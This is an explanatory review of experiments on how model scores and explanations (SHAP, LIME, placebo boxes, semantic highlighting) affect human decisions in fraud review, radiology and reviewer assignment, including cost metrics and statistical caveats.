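It seems strange that a useful model could lower accuracy, because an ideal reasoner would give any extra information the weight it deserves, including none, and so would never do worse on average. Jesus and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because orders in the review band lie close to the model's decision threshold, where they are hardest for it to classify. A score of 900 would be strong evidence of fraud, but the retailer normally declines such orders automatically, and the experiment included none. Scores in the band range only from 500 to 617, so they do little to separate frauds from honest orders, and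 an analyst who relies on them has less reason to study an order's details.

A much larger experiment in medicine found the same pattern. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and measured their accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions, yet on average their accuracy did not improve. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

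Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to radiologists counting some of the evidence twice. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came largely from the same X-ray. They also gave the AI's prediction too little weight overall, but in the researchers' model that error alone could not make anyone worse off than having no AI.

An invented fraud case shows how double counting works. Suppose that 15 of every 100 orders in the band are fraudulent, and that a mismatched address is three times as common among frauds as among honest orders. An analyst who notices a mismatch should multiply the odds of fraud by three, from 15:85 to 45:85, which is a 35% chance. Suppose also that the order's score is high only because of the mismatch, so the score adds nothing to what the analyst already knows. If the analyst still treats it as a second,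 equally strong warning, the odds become 135:85, or a 61% chance, and the analyst declines an order that is probably honest. The same mistake with a reassuring fact, such as a long purchase history, would lead the analyst to approve a fraud.

In principle, an explanation could fix this problem. A red mark beside the address would show the analyst that the score already accounts for the mismatch. Jesus and colleagues did not test whether their analysts reasoned this way, and X-rays differ from online orders in many ways. But the radiology result makes the drop in accuracy more believable than data from three analysts alone would, because every score they saw in the experiment came from the range where the model's predictions are uncertain.

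*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that people who could see a model's confidence relied on it more when its confidence was high, as they should. Their accuracy still did not improve, partly because they seldom disagreed with the model in those cases, and their own predictions were no better than the model's when its confidence was low. At the retailer, this selection keeps most high-confidence cases from reaching an analyst.

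Hiding the score for orders in the band would give up the 15 seconds per order that it saved, and analysts might also miss more fraud. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested a similar policy with clinicians, withholding predictions when the AI was uncertain and telling the clinicians so. This reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions, but the clinicians missed more patients who needed treatment.

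### Support for explanations, or a warning?

Whether the explanations help depends on which arm is the baseline. A retailer that has already decided to show the score, perhaps because it needs fast decisions, would compare the explainers with the score-only arm. There, explanations seem to recover much of the accuracy lost by showing the score alone, while adding little or no time. A retailer that is still deciding whether to show analysts any model output would compare the explainers with the data-only arm, which had the highest accuracy and recall. Compared with that arm, showing the score with an explanation saves time but may let more fraud through.

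Jesus and colleagues concluded that the popular explainers had a worse effect than one would want, and they cautioned against adopting such methods blindly. Amarasinghe and colleagues, whose team included Jesus, mistakenly write that the 2021 paper attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to the explainers. The paper states that the improvement over the score-only arm was not significant, and accuracy was even higher with data alone.

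The evidence for either reading is weak, and later experiments have not strengthened the case for explanations. When Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test with a realistic share of fraud, the score raised accuracy instead of lowering it, so there was no loss of accuracy for explanations to reverse. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) accounted for practice by randomising the conditions and adjusting for how many cases each person had already reviewed. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews on fraud, credit and other risk data. People became faster with practice, but no more accurate. None of the eight versions of SHAP's method they tested improved accuracy over no explanation, though several made people more confident.

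## The second fraud experiment: real fraud rates, real costs and placebo explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran the fraud experiment again with the same retailer and the same three analysts, on orders the analysts had not seen. They posted the results in 2022 and published them in 2024 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. They suspected that the shortcuts in the first experiment had distorted its results, so they tried to bring the task closer to the analysts' normal work.

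| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | About 50% | 15%, as in the review band |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Measure of correct decisions | Accuracy, recall, false positive rate | Percent Dollar Regret |
| Orders per arm | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Explanations | LIME, SHAP, TreeInterpreter | The same three, plus two placebos |
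| Questions after each order | Only with explanations | In every arm |
| Interviews | None | With all three analysts |

The share of fraud matters because the analysts usually approve doubtful orders, which works well in the review band but badly in a sample where half the orders are fraudulent.

Analysts could escalate an order to a senior colleague, so they didn't have to guess about orders they would normally pass on. Escalation also gives a measure of confidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. The experiment had no senior analysts, so the team assumed that every escalated order ended in the right decision after another ten minutes of work.

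The second experiment's larger arms make most measurements more precise, but it has less evidence than the first about how explanations affect recall, the share of fraud that analysts catch, because each arm contains fewer frauds. At a fraud rate of 15%, 500 orders contain about 75 frauds, while each 200-order arm in the first experiment had about 100.

### The placebo boxes

A placebo explanation looks like a real explanation but shows random or irrelevant inputs, much as a sugar pill stands in for the drug in a trial. If analysts decide better with an explanation than with the score alone, the information in it may have helped them, or seeing it may just have made them look at the order for longer. A placebo would also make them look for longer, but without giving them useful information.

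In one arm, the box listed six inputs picked at random from those available to the model. In the other, it listed six facts chosen to have no connection with fraud, such as the customer's middle name, the house number, the last two digits of the card, the seconds on the order's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4. The analysts could check all of these against the order. Each fact was marked red or green at random.

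### Percent Dollar Regret

The retailer loses more from some kinds of mistakes than from others, and more on a large order than on a small one. Accuracy doesn't reflect either difference. Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) is the revenue the retailer loses to wrong decisions, as a percentage of the revenue it would have had if every decision were right, so a lower PDR is better.

To calculate it, Amarasinghe and colleagues needed to put a price on each kind of mistake. They took what they could from the retailer's data and asked the analysts about the rest:

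- An honest customer's future purchases are worth three times the current order (λ = 3). Customers came back 2.3 times in a year on average, and the team allowed for later years.
- If an analyst declines an honest order, the retailer loses the sale half the time (β = 0.5), because the customer may pay with another card. The data did not reveal the true rate, so this is an assumption.
- The retailer loses that customer for good one time in ten (δ = 0.1).
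- Approving a fraud costs three times the order's value. The retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and pays a surcharge, and it also risks attracting more fraud and penalties from card processors.

As multiples of the order's value, the outcomes are:

| Order | Decision | Revenue | Loss compared with the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Approve | 4 | 0 |
| Honest | Decline | 3.2 | 0.8 |
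| Fraudulent | Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Fraudulent | Approve | −3 | 3 |

The formula is then

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{i\in F}3\,v_i}{\sum_{i\in H}(1+\lambda)\,v_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the value of order $i$, $D$ is the set of honest orders that analysts declined, $F$ is the set of frauds they approved, and $H$ is the set of all honest orders.

For example, an analyst reviews ten orders of $100 each, two of them fraudulent. The analyst approves one of the frauds, which costs $300, and declines one honest order, which costs $80. Perfect decisions would have brought in $400 from each of the eight honest orders, or $3,200. PDR is the $380 lost divided by $3,200, or 11.9%.

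The paper's formula has a sign error. The paper sets the weight for an approved fraud, α, at −3, which is right for revenue, but then adds it to the losses. Used as printed, the formula would count approved fraud as a gain and give a PDR of −6.9% in the example. The error seems to be only in the printed formula. If α is +3 and all orders have equal value, the published error rates give a PDR of 9.1% in the score-only arm, close to the 8.9% that the paper reports.

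Given these costs, an analyst who wants to lose as little money as possible should decline any order with more than a 21% chance of fraud. At 21%, the expected loss from approving (3 × 0.21) equals the expected loss from declining (0.8 × 0.79). An analyst who wants to be right as often as possible should decline only orders with more than a 50% chance of fraud. Following the retailer's interests therefore means declining many orders that turn out to be honest, which lowers the analyst's accuracy.

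### Results

| What the analysts saw | PDR | Mean time | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
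| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

No difference in PDR between any two arms was statistically significant. As in the first experiment, the threshold was a p-value of 0.10.

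An analyst who approved every order would again be right 85% of the time, more often than in any of the seven arms. If all orders had the same value, that analyst's PDR would be about 13%, worse than in any arm. Both figures follow from the fraud rate and are not experimental results. Accuracy and PDR also conflict for LIME, which had the highest accuracy of any arm but also the worst PDR (the highest).

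The score itself improved accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03). Almost all of this came from declining fewer honest orders, since the analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without the score. Declining an honest order costs less than approving a fraudulent one, so PDR fell by only 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so its score adds little to what they would have worked out for themselves.

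### Where the time went

The score cut the mean time per order by 28 seconds (p = 0.0001). SHAP then added about 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter about 14 (p = 0.03). LIME added 6, which was not significant.

These times include the ten-minute penalty for each escalated order, and that has a large effect on the averages. With data alone, the analysts escalated 5.9% of orders, which adds 35 seconds to the mean. Taking the penalty out of every arm gives a rough idea of how long the analysts themselves spent:

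| What the analysts saw | Published mean | Part due to escalation | Analysts' own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79 s | 35 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 51 s | 13 s | 38 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 67 s | 19 s | 48 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 66 s | 17 s | 49 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58 s | 16 s | 42 s |
| Data, score and random inputs | 56 s | 7 s | 49 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 62 s | 10 s | 53 s |

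So the score made the analysts only about 6 seconds faster at their own work. The other 22 seconds came from escalating fewer orders, about 11 in 500 instead of about 30. That still saves the retailer time if the analysts were right to escalate less often, but the amount depends on the assumed ten minutes per escalation.

SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations each added 10 or 11 seconds of the analysts' own time per order, and the rest of the slowdown came from a few extra escalations. The retailer had up to 34,000 orders in the review band over eight weeks, so an extra 10 seconds on each would take up to about 94 hours.

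Analysts were 11 seconds faster with random explanations than with SHAP (p = 0.08), but the whole difference comes from the time penalty for escalated orders, because they escalated ten fewer orders in the random arm. Without the penalty, their reviews took just as long in both arms. This counts against Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that the analysts, who saw SHAP first and the placebos last, may have been faster because they had learned to ignore explanations that did not help.

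### Did the contents of the box matter?

Real explanations apparently did not lead to better decisions than placebos did. PDR was 9.7% to 11.6% with real explanations and 9.0% and 9.7% with the placebos. The irrelevant facts slowed the analysts down compared with the score alone (p = 0.08), by about as much as the real explanations did. The simplest reading is that any explanation box gave the analysts more to read, and that real reasons were no more useful to them than invented ones.

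The analysts could tell the difference, though. After each order, they rated their confidence and the quality of the information they had.

| What the analysts saw | Sure of the decision (5 out of 5) | Good information (4 or 5 out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% |
| Data and score | 24% | 54% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 27% | 64% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% |
| Data, score and LIME | 36% | 68% |

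LIME and TreeInterpreter significantly raised the share of orders on which the analysts felt sure. With the placebo explanations, confidence fell to about the level of the score-only arm. The analysts also rated the information they were given lower than in the data-only arm, although they had the same data and the score as well. Confidence had been rising throughout the experiment until then, so practice might explain some of the increase, but it can't explain the drop at the end.

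The analysts' ratings didn't track their performance. They were most confident with LIME, the arm with the highest PDR. The placebo explanations lowered their opinion of the information but did not lead them to escalate more orders.

### Fewer orders declined

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not change what the analysts did, but one of their results does not fit this conclusion well. The analysts declined significantly fewer orders with SHAP and LIME than with the score alone (p = 0.03), and the two placebo arms had similarly low rates. They approved more honest orders but also more frauds.

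Reviewers caught 49.3% of frauds when they saw only the score, and between 29.9% and 40.5% when they also saw one of the five kinds of box, one of which held irrelevant facts. The published rates imply that they caught about 37 of 75 frauds in the score-only arm, 28 to 30 in each arm with real explanations, and 23 of 77 in the arm with irrelevant facts. No single explainer's drop is statistically significant. Reviewers caught 37% of frauds across all five box arms combined, and a gap that large from the score-only arm would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the boxes had no effect.

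That is weak evidence, because it is one of many comparisons someone could choose after seeing the results. Every box also came after the score-only stage, so tiredness or boredom might explain the result too. Still, a missed fraud is the expensive mistake here. PDR barely changed in most of these arms, perhaps because the additional frauds that the analysts missed were mostly small orders, but a retailer could not count on that continuing.

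### What the analysts said

In the interviews, the three analysts said they used the box differently. One found that it could point to data worth a closer look, but paid attention only if the reasons kept agreeing with experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and got through orders much faster as a result. The third read every explanation carefully and checked it against the order.

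This last habit might have exaggerated the slowdown. Amarasinghe and colleagues think analysts would do less of this checking with live orders, when they have less time. One analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than real work because there were so few orders to review.

The analysts also pointed out that their goals change. Managers tell them what to prioritise, and they need to review faster in busy periods such as Black Friday. A single set of costs can't represent all of this, although PDR comes much closer than accuracy does.

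### How firm the conclusions are

The finding on PDR does not depend on the exact costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated PDR with the loss from an approved fraud set from one to six times the order's value, and they also varied the other costs. No combination produced a significant difference between arms.

The experiment's failure to find a difference is good evidence against a very large benefit but only weak evidence against a modest one. PDR depends mostly on the frauds that analysts approve, and the score-only arm had only about 38 of those. Even if every order had the same value, the difference between two arms would have a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, and unequal values make it wider. SHAP's PDR was 0.8 points higher than the score-only arm's, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 2 points, which would cut the retailer's losses from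 wrong decisions by a quarter, to an increase of nearly 4.

The evidence on time is stronger. The arms ran in a fixed order, with data first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice normally makes people faster, so it may account for part of the score's benefit, but it would tend to hide any slowdown from explanations. Novelty is a more plausible cause of the slowdown, particularly for SHAP, which was the first type of explanation the analysts saw. With more time they might have learned to read it quickly.

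The analysts might also have learned to use it better with feedback. In their normal work, they get regular feedback on their performance and on particular orders they got wrong. They got none in the experiment, so they could not find out when to trust the reasons.

The three analysts were the retailer's entire review team, so the result is directly relevant to that retailer. One was much faster than the other two, and Amarasinghe and colleagues checked whether such differences could explain the results. They fitted models that adjusted for the analyst and, when the outcome was time, for the order's value as well. The effects on time stayed almost the same. However, adjusting for differences among these three analysts can't show how other analysts would behave.

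### Why the two experiments differ

On the value of explanations, the two experiments differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They present their results as drastically different from those of the first experiment, but Jesus and colleagues had not found a significant gain in accuracy over the score-only arm either.

The score lowered accuracy in the first experiment but raised it in the second. Because the experiments had such different shares of fraud, the table compares the arms by their accuracy on an equal mix of fraudulent and honest orders.

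| What the analysts saw | First experiment | Second experiment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60.1% | 65.0% | +4.9 |
| Data and score | 52.7% | 68.7% | +16.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.5% | 63.9% | +4.4 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.4% | 64.2% | +7.8 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.5% | 65.4% | +6.9 |

Four of the five arms improved by 4 to 8 points. The score-only arm improved by 16, more than chance would plausibly produce. The explanations seemed to help in the first experiment and do slight harm in the second, mainly because the score-only arm, which is their baseline, improved more than the others.

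Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the experiments' design, especially the share of fraud. The analysts' behaviour partly supports this explanation. They declined 19–25% of orders in the first experiment, where half the orders were fraudulent, and 12–22% in the second, where 15% were. The analysts seem to have had much the same habits in both experiments, and those habits suited the second sample far better.

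That explains why the analysts did poorly in the first experiment, but not why the score made them worse. Inexperience with the score or a hard batch of orders might still be the reason. By the second experiment, the analysts had done the exercise once and could escalate the orders they found hardest. Too much changed between the two experiments to tell these possibilities apart.

### Later experiments with fraud analysts

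As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the seven-arm experiment, or a larger controlled experiment in which all the participants are fraud analysts. The closest study is the randomised 2026 experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, which avoids the fixed-order problem. But few of its participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of its five datasets was about fraud.

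Participants saw the model score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short sentences based on those attributions, for example, that an age of 70 is high. The eight versions of SHAP differed in how they treated an input whose value was still hidden. One filled in zero, another used the average, and others drew values from other cases.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report the effects on accuracy as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and values above 1 mean more correct decisions. The eight estimates ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none was significant. This experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit either, because the 95% interval for the version with the best estimate runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise that to 80%.

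Three of the versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% or more. The retailer's experiment showed the same pattern, but here practice can't explain it. The professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants, though they were about 12% faster on a typical case. The researchers estimated the explanations' effects for all participants together, so the results don't show whether the explanations helped professionals in particular.

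Some organisations have put explanations into daily use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A detection model identifies suspicious accounts, and a language model writes an explanation of why each one looks suspicious. Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. They found that the explanations gave clear guidance and drew their attention to warning signs unrelated to payments, which they might not normally monitor.

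That would be a real benefit, and a list of familiar facts about an online order is less likely to provide it. But the comparison was with an older rule-based system, so the analysts got a new detector and new explanations at the same time.

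## Matching documents: the stand-in experiment for assigning reviewers to papers

The fraud experiments relied on three busy professionals, so some of the researchers behind the second one, including Chen and Talwalkar, began their next study with a cheaper "proxy task", a simplified version of a real job that paid online participants can do. The real job was choosing reviewers for scientific papers, where a model scores the options and a person decides, as in fraud review. This time an explainer had a clear effect, with SHAP making people's decisions worse. Highlighting that did not explain the model made their decisions better.

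### How conferences assign reviewers

Large conferences receive too many papers to match with reviewers by hand. The 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which covers language technology, had 4,864 submissions and 4,490 reviewers (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, 2023).

Conferences therefore use software to give each pair of paper and reviewer an affinity score, a number for how closely the reviewer's past papers match the submission. Early software compared keywords. Newer software uses a language model to turn each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts on similar subjects. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Most reviewers have several past papers, so the software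 has to combine several similarities into one score. Pan, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Paper-to-Paper*, average the three highest as one part of their system:

$$s(p,r)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i\in T}\frac{e_p\cdot e_i}{\lVert e_p\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}.$$

Here $e_p$ is the embedding of the submission, $T$ is the set of the reviewer's three most similar papers, and $e_i$ is the embedding of one of them. If the three similarities are 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84, the score is 0.88, no matter how many unrelated papers the reviewer has written.

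Many venues also ask reviewers to bid, which means saying in advance which papers they would like to review. AAAI has combined the two by raising the text score $c$, which lies between 0 and 1, to a power $b$ that depends on the bid. For a text score of 0.5, the results are:

| Bid | Power $b$ | Combined score $c^b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.63 |
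| No bid | 1 | 0.50 |
| Not willing | 20 | 0.000001 |

A reviewer with a text score of 0.8 and no bid stays at 0.8, so a reviewer who bid eagerly can rank higher despite a weaker publication match.

A matching program then chooses all the assignments together. It usually tries to maximize the total score while giving every paper enough reviewers, limiting each reviewer's load and avoiding conflicts of interest. Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, point out that maximizing the total can concentrate the unsuitable reviewers on a few papers, so some programs aim for a more even spread.

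Finally, a person checks or changes the result. At a conference this is usually an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers. Area chairs vary in how much they decide. At the NIPS 2016 machine-learning conference, the area chair chose one senior reviewer for each paper and software assigned five more (*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, 2017). At journals, editors have this role. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one journal where the editor sees all eligible reviewers ranked by affinity score and has to pick three.

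Human checks matter because affinity scores are often wrong. Stelmakh and colleagues asked 58 researchers to rate their own expertise on papers they had read in the past year, which produced 477 ratings. The team then tested whether popular algorithms could tell which of two papers a researcher was better qualified to review. The algorithms were wrong 12–30% of the time when the researcher's expertise on the two papers differed greatly, and 36–43% of the time when it was high on both, compared with 50% for random guessing.

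### What area chairs want to see

In late 2021, Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers surveyed language technology researchers about reviewer assignment (*What Factors Should Paper-Reviewer Assignments Rely On?*, 2022). They analysed 180 responses, 30 of them from area chairs. About half of the area chairs complained that they got too little information about reviewers.

The survey also asked everyone to rate how important various factors were for a good match, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important), with 0 for "not sure".

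| Factor | Mean importance |
|---|---|
| Reviewer has worked on the same task | 3.95 |
| Reviewer bid on the paper | 3.85 |
| Reviewer has worked with the same method | 3.72 |
| Reviewer has written the same type of paper | 3.32 |
| Area chair knows and trusts the reviewer | 3.11 |
| Reviewer has worked with the same kind of data | 2.81 |
| Affinity score is high | 1.99 |

Counting "not sure" as 0 lowers the averages, but the ranking stays the same without those answers.

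Although affinity scores came last, area chairs had mixed views of them. They rated the scores among the most useful kinds of information they had received, along with bids and links to reviewers' profiles. But 20%, or six of the 30 area chairs, found the scores not very useful or not useful at all, a larger share than for any other kind of information. Kim and colleagues cite this 20% as a reason to give area chairs more than a score.

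Few of the area chairs surveyed had ever received an explanation of the matching score, and many were unsure whether one would be useful. Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers argue that the goal should be to help chairs quickly find the relevant facts about a reviewer, such as whether the reviewer has used the paper's main method. They consider explaining the score the wrong goal because chairs do not need to understand the matching system.

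Area chairs still get scores and raw records. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024, with changes from February 2025) cover a review system that several language-technology conferences share. It runs on OpenReview, a platform for managing peer review. For each candidate reviewer, area chairs see an affinity score, a seniority flag, an affiliation, the current workload, links to publication profiles and, if the reviewer has entered one, a research area. The guidelines explain how to interpret the score. For example, a combined score between 1 and 2 means that the reviewer works in the paper's subject track. They don't mention showing area chairs the reasons for a particular score.

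A 2026 tutorial from the medical-imaging conference MICCAI, *Adding Committee Members and Assigning Reviewers to Papers*, describes a similar process on the same platform. Organisers compute the scores and run the matching program. Before releasing the assignments, they check that every paper has enough reviewers with relevant expertise, that nobody has a conflict of interest, and that workloads are balanced. The tutorial does not mention explanations. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, also asks area chairs to recruit expert reviewers themselves in its 2026 *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines*.

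Much like a fraud analyst in the score-only arm, an area chair in 2026 therefore has a score and a long record to search. The obvious addition would be highlighting that shows where to look.

### A task for online participants

To find out what kind of highlighting would help, Kim and colleagues used a task with the same structure as reviewer assignment. Participants read a short summary of a news story and chose which of three articles it summarised. The summary stood in for the submitted paper and the articles for the candidate reviewers. A study with real area chairs would have required recruiting busy experts, working inside a conference's software, and waiting a long time to learn how each assignment went.

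The summaries and articles came from a public collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. For each summary, the right answer was the article it came from, and the two wrong answers were the other articles in the collection with the highest affinity scores. The affinity score was the cosine similarity between a language model's embeddings of the summary and the article. Participants saw this score beside each article.

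The team sorted the questions by hand into easy and hard ones. The three articles in an easy question covered clearly different topics or events, while those in a hard question shared a topic and differed only in small details. The article with the highest score was the right answer to every easy question but to only 33.3% of the hard ones, the same rate as guessing among three articles.

Several articles often reported the same event, so more than one could fit the summary. In these cases the team added a detail to the summary that appeared only in the right article. For example, one summary described the eruption of the Calbuco volcano in Chile, and all three articles contained everything in it. The team added that volcanic flows had raised river levels and forced thousands of people to leave, which only the right article reported.

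Kim and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance of the experiment, recruited 275 adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific, and excluded four who failed attention checks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five groups, so the groups had the same amount of practice, unlike the stages of the fraud experiments. Everyone had two practice questions with feedback, then answered 4 easy and 12 hard questions in random order, with at most three minutes for each. Correct answers earned a bonus, which was largest for answers given within 30 seconds.

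### Four kinds of highlighting

All five groups saw the summary, the articles and the affinity scores. The control group saw nothing else, which makes it a score-only arm. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of highlighting in the articles.

Kim and colleagues used SHAP to explain the affinity score, with an attribution for each word or part of a word in an article. Text that raised the score appeared in cyan and text that lowered it in pink, with darker shades for larger effects. They chose SHAP over two other feature-attribution methods because its attributions looked least like random numbers.

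BERTSum, an automatic summariser, picked out the three most important sentences in each article. It did not use the query summary, so it would have highlighted the same sentences whatever the participant was looking for.

The team designed the other two methods for this task. For each sentence of the summary, both methods find the three most similar sentences in every article. Each summary sentence has its own colour, which also marks its matches in the articles, with darker shades for closer matches. Phrases that appear word for word in both texts get the darkest shade. This lets a participant go straight from a claim in the summary to the places in each article most likely to confirm it.

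The two methods differ in how they measure similarity. The co-occurrence method compares the words themselves, using a measure called ROUGE-L:

$$F_1=\frac{2L}{m+n},$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of words in the two sentences and $L$ is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, with or without gaps. Take "volcanic flows made river levels rise" and "river levels rose due to volcanic flows". They mean nearly the same thing, but the longest shared series has only two words, so the measure is 4/13, or 0.31. The semantic method compares embeddings of the sentences instead, which makes it better at recognising a paraphrase.

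Neither method uses the model that produced the affinity scores, so neither is a post-hoc explanation. If the team had replaced that model, SHAP's colours would have changed and these highlights would have stayed the same. The highlights describe the documents, which is closer to what Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers had recommended. In the volcano question, both methods clearly marked the sentence about rising rivers in the right article, but SHAP and BERTSum did not.

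### Results

| What participants saw | Accuracy on hard questions | p-value against control | Time per hard question | Time per easy question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only (control) | 46.6% | – | 41.7 s | 34.4 s |
| Scores and SHAP | 35.2% | 0.0016 | Less than control | Less than control |
| Scores and BERTSum | 36.7% | 0.0056 | 48.9 s | 36.0 s |
| Scores and co-occurrence highlights | Between control and semantic | 0.0030 | Less than control | Less than control |
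| Scores and semantic highlights | 58.6% | 0.0030 | 32.9 s | 26.6 s |

The semantic highlights raised the average from about 5.6 correct answers out of 12 to 7.0, and participants took about a fifth less time. SHAP lowered the average to 4.2. All four differences in accuracy were statistically significant, even after a correction for the higher chance of a false positive when making four comparisons. The correction in effect requires each p-value to be below about 0.013 instead of 0.05.

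The sizes of the effects are less certain. The team's sample-size calculation implies that individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With about 54 people in each group, each difference has a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points. SHAP's true effect could be a loss of about 4 to 19 points, and the semantic method's a gain of about 4 to 20.

By reading the articles, the control group did 13 points better than they would have by always picking the one with the highest score. SHAP removed almost all of that advantage. Participants with SHAP were also faster than the control group, so they may have read less and followed the scores or the colours more. Kim and colleagues do not report how often people chose the highest-scoring article, so we can't rule out that participants found the colours confusing and guessed.

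The time pressure probably made both helpful and misleading highlights more influential. Few people can read three news articles in 42 seconds, so most participants must have skimmed. People who skim read what stands out, and a highlight in the wrong place draws their attention away from the detail that determines the answer.

On easy questions, accuracy was similar in all five groups and slightly below the 100% that people would have reached by following the scores. The team had not planned statistical tests for these questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that a tool could first judge a case's difficulty and show highlights only for hard ones. That would keep people from second-guessing a good score, but it would lose the 8 seconds that the semantic highlights saved on each easy question.

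Participants had little idea which highlights helped. In all four groups with highlights, most people said the highlights were helpful, including the SHAP and BERTSum groups, whose accuracy had fallen. Each person saw only one kind of display, so they had nothing to compare it with. Their other answers differed somewhat between methods. The SHAP group was divided over which information on the screen was most helpful, while most people in the other three groups named the highlights. The SHAP group was also the most likely to say there were too many highlights.

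### Is SHAP to blame, or the way it was shown?

The complaint about too many highlights matters because the team displayed SHAP's output without simplifying it. Participants saw the text of three articles highlighted in many shades of two colours, whereas the fraud analysts saw six reasons in plain language. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that trimming the output might help and leave the effect of the amount of highlighting to future research.

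SHAP therefore differed from the successful methods in two ways. It explained the model instead of comparing the documents, and it coloured individual words instead of whole sentences. A version of SHAP that marked only a few sentences would help to separate the effects of these differences. Kim and colleagues considered applying SHAP to one summary sentence at a time but rejected the idea because SHAP is meant to explain a prediction as a whole. A placebo group given random highlights, like the placebo arms in the second fraud experiment, would also have shown whether colouring the text was enough to lower accuracy.

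The main problem on the hard questions was that the highest-scoring option was wrong two times out of three. Tidier colours would not fix this, because even a faithful explanation of the scores would mostly have given reasons for the wrong choice.

The experiment also had no arm without affinity scores, so it can't show whether the scores themselves helped. On hard questions they may well have lowered accuracy, because they looked informative but weren't. People who saw only the summary and articles might have scored higher than 46.6%.

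### How much the task favoured the successful methods

The semantic and co-occurrence highlights suited this task unusually well. A news summary restates its article, so the right article nearly always contains sentences similar to those in the summary. When the team added a detail to the summary that was found only in the right article, this advantage grew, because the methods could highlight a close match there but none as close in the other two articles. Kim and colleagues say they designed the methods for questions of this kind.

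A reviewer's papers are less direct evidence of expertise. Pan and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who has published extensively on a submission's topic but mostly does theoretical analysis, when the submission needs someone who can judge experiments. The reviewer's abstracts might contain many sentences similar to those in the submission's abstract without revealing this mismatch. Highlighting those sentences could then make a poor choice look well supported.

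A better affinity score might also have produced the same gain without highlights. The semantic method already calculates how well each article matches each sentence of the summary, so a program could compare the articles' weakest matches and pick the article with the strongest one. In the volcano question, that would probably be the article that mentions the rivers. Kim and colleagues do not report how accurate this rule would be. If it beat 58.6%, the practical lesson would be to improve the affinity score, which they suggest doing with the extracted information.

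Scores also did worse on the experiment's hard questions than they seem to do in real assignments. Choosing the candidate with the highest score was no better than chance in the experiment, while the algorithms that Stelmakh and colleagues tested were right in 57–64% of hard comparisons, where chance is 50%. The tests are not equivalent, because the experiment compares candidates for a document and Stelmakh and colleagues compare papers for a reviewer. Still, relying on scores does less harm when they carry some information.

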